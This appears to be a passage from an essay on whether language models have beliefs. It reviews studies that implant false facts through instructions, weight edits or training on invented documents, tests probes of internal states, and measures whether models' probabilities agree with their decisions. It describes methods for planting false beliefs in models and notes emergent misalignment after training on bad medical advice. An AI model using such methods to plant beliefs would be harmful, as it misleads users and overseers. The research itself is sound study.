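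They compared three ways to implant a claim. The first was to put it in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second was to alter the weights that seemed to store the true fact. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then tested the model in situations that the documents did not describe. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining their equipment. Both the instructions and the documents usually made the model rely on the false claim in tasks like these. Altering particular weights was much less effective.

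The researchers told both the instructed model and the trained one that they had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The instructed model often gave the claim up, while the trained model usually kept it, unless it was one of the obviously false ones, and sometimes tried to convince its opponent. In a separate test, the researchers had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B think for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and this made almost no difference.

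Both models would give Amira the same answer about her cake and write the same oven software. The belief ascription is useful because it distinguishes them. If we say that the trained model believes cakes bake at 450°F and the instructed one doesn't, we will expect only the trained model to stick to that temperature when Amira quotes her cookbook. A developer could predict this from how each model got the claim and how plausible the claim was. But Amira doesn't know this history, and even the developer could not have listed in advance every question to which oven temperatures are relevant.

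Ascribing a belief is less useful for the claim about gravity. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. It meets the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions but not the third. Someone told that the model believes the law would wrongly expect it to miss the error in a textbook, and someone told that it doesn't would wrongly trust it to calculate an orbit. We should instead tell each of them how the model handles the kind of task they have in mind.

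A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tries to remove the difference between instructing a model and training it. The researchers trained a model on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place at the start of each document, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that place as something it already knew. This worked nearly as well as training the model separately on each fact on some tests, but not on others. It worked better when the training included more facts. If the method succeeded completely, a model might have one firm belief about cakes in Amira's conversation and a different one in her neighbour's, and we would have to ascribe these beliefs to the conversations.

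### Readings from inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a model's answers by measuring its internal states. They often use a probe, a simple statistical test trained to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a model as it processes them. They can apply the probe to a new statement to see whether the model processes it more like the true statements or the false ones.

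Slocum and colleagues found that both instructions and training could make an ordinary probe classify the false claims as true, except for the most absurd ones. Anyone who relied on this probe would have missed the difference that appeared when the researchers challenged the models. The researchers then designed a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods. It detected most of them, but not the most plausible ones the model had learned from documents.

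They do not infer that the model disbelieved the claims the stricter probe flagged. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than normal web pages, and the probe may have been detecting that difference. It also responded to features the model uses for hypothetical situations, so the model may have been treating some of the claims more as suppositions than as facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared probe readings with behaviour when a model plays a character. They used 15 characters, including Darwin and other historical figures, and collected false statements that each would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether". They created the characters in several ways, two of which involved training. One trained the model on 300 examples of the character answering questions. The other, a more thorough method called Open Character Training,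 also taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and had it reflect on itself in character.

For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on many other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tested this model on several kinds of false statements, including denials of historical atrocities.

In each case they measured how far training moved the false statements on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a statement, then asked it, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They checked, too, whether it used the statement when answering a related question. The table gives their main results for Llama 3.3 70B.

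| Training | Movement towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 figure is for false statements about historical evils, where the effect was strongest. The other two figures in that row cover all the kinds of statement tested.

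With only the 300 examples, the model played Darwin convincingly but soon gave up the aether, often while still speaking as Darwin. So "Darwin believes in the aether" predicts what this character will assert, but not what he will do when someone doubts him. We would predict more by saying that the model is playing Darwin and doesn't itself believe in the aether. After Open Character Training, ascribing the belief to Darwin predicts the character's behaviour much better.

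Standing by a claim isn't a perfect sign of belief either. The model trained on bad medical advice stood by ordinary truths only 35 per cent of the time, less often than it stood by its falsehoods, but it would be odd to conclude that it doubted most of those truths.

The probe readings helped predict behaviour. Among the models trained on examples, a statement with a reading well below average had about a 7 per cent chance of surviving the challenge, compared with 27 per cent for one well above average. Sturgeon and colleagues say the relationship is not strong, with a correlation of 0.21, and acknowledge that their probes may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

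Other studies have found information inside a model that hardly affects its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a very small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were "no". A probe of its internal states answered 89.8 per cent of the same questions correctly. The probe seems to have relied partly on how plausible the proposed answers were, but it also did well on questions that reused the same words in different roles, where plausibility was little help.

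The model didn't use its information about the right answers when it responded, so saying that it secretly believed them fails Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition. That ascription would also lead us to expect about 600 answers of "no", whereas "it always says yes" predicts every answer the model gave. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes the same point about models working through a problem with corrupted information. A probe can detect the corruption, but it can't necessarily predict what the model will do.

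Readings of a model's internal states can be more informative than its own account of what it thinks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the two in games where players must infer hidden information, and the internal readings were more accurate in four cases out of five. Internal readings can also follow the model's answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer and kept applying it as the user went on talking. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

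*Not One Belief* also describes earlier work in which models' stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the models assigned to their words were a better guide to correctness. Jenson would probably say that models' beliefs are fragile, since different ways of measuring them disagree. We could also conclude that these methods measure different things, only some of which deserve to be called "belief".

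### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for the kind of agreement Jenson demands, but among a model's answers and decisions. They tested nine models of varying ability on three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each subject had 500 cases, and they asked a model 16 questions about each case. The model had to say how likely something was in three of the questions and make a decision in the other 13.

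Twelve of the decisions come in matching sets of three. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability *p* of having kidney disease. In one question, the model can take a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. The expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), so the model should accept if *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). In another, missing a case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same threshold. The third is an instruction to act if the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1).

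For example, the threshold is 0.2 if *r* is 4 and about 0.33 if *r* is 2. A model that gives the patient a probability of 0.3 should say yes to all three questions when *r* is 4, and no to all three when *r* is 2. If it accepts the bet but refuses to act in the other two cases, no single value of *p* fits its answers, just as none fitted Omar's bet and his lack of an umbrella.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate one number for each case, then used that number to predict the model's other answers. They checked whether the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs correctly. They remained accurate when the researchers left out one of the three kinds of question, or one of the three subjects, when working out how the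 number related to a model's decisions.

The weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder still think some of them had something like a degree of belief, because all their decisions tended to rise and fall together. But predicting these models would also require knowing how each question was worded.

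The capable models are like the patients on Ash ward in the invented hospital. If a capable model reports that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease, we can predict most of its other decisions about the patient. For the best models, this report alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A weaker model's report is less predictive, as on Birch ward.

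Ascribing the belief to the model usually lets us predict its decisions better than we could from the patient's age and blood pressure alone. In the test with separate passages of reasoning, the details of each case were the same every time, but the model still reached different decisions. An observer who knew only the details would have to make the same prediction for every run, while one who also knew the probability reported in that run could usually do better. A critic might point out that the passage of reasoning is one of the conditions too, and that we could read it. But we would then have to work out what the model was likely to decide after writing it, and the reported probability is a quick way to do so.

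Each of these decisions answered a single question, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to later research. A model that reports a probability of 0.3 and recommends a kidney test might fail to order one when it has access to the hospital's booking system and twenty other tasks to do. To decide whether this failure was evidence that it lacked the belief, we would have to find out whether it had lost track of the patient, misunderstood the system or followed an instruction to save money.
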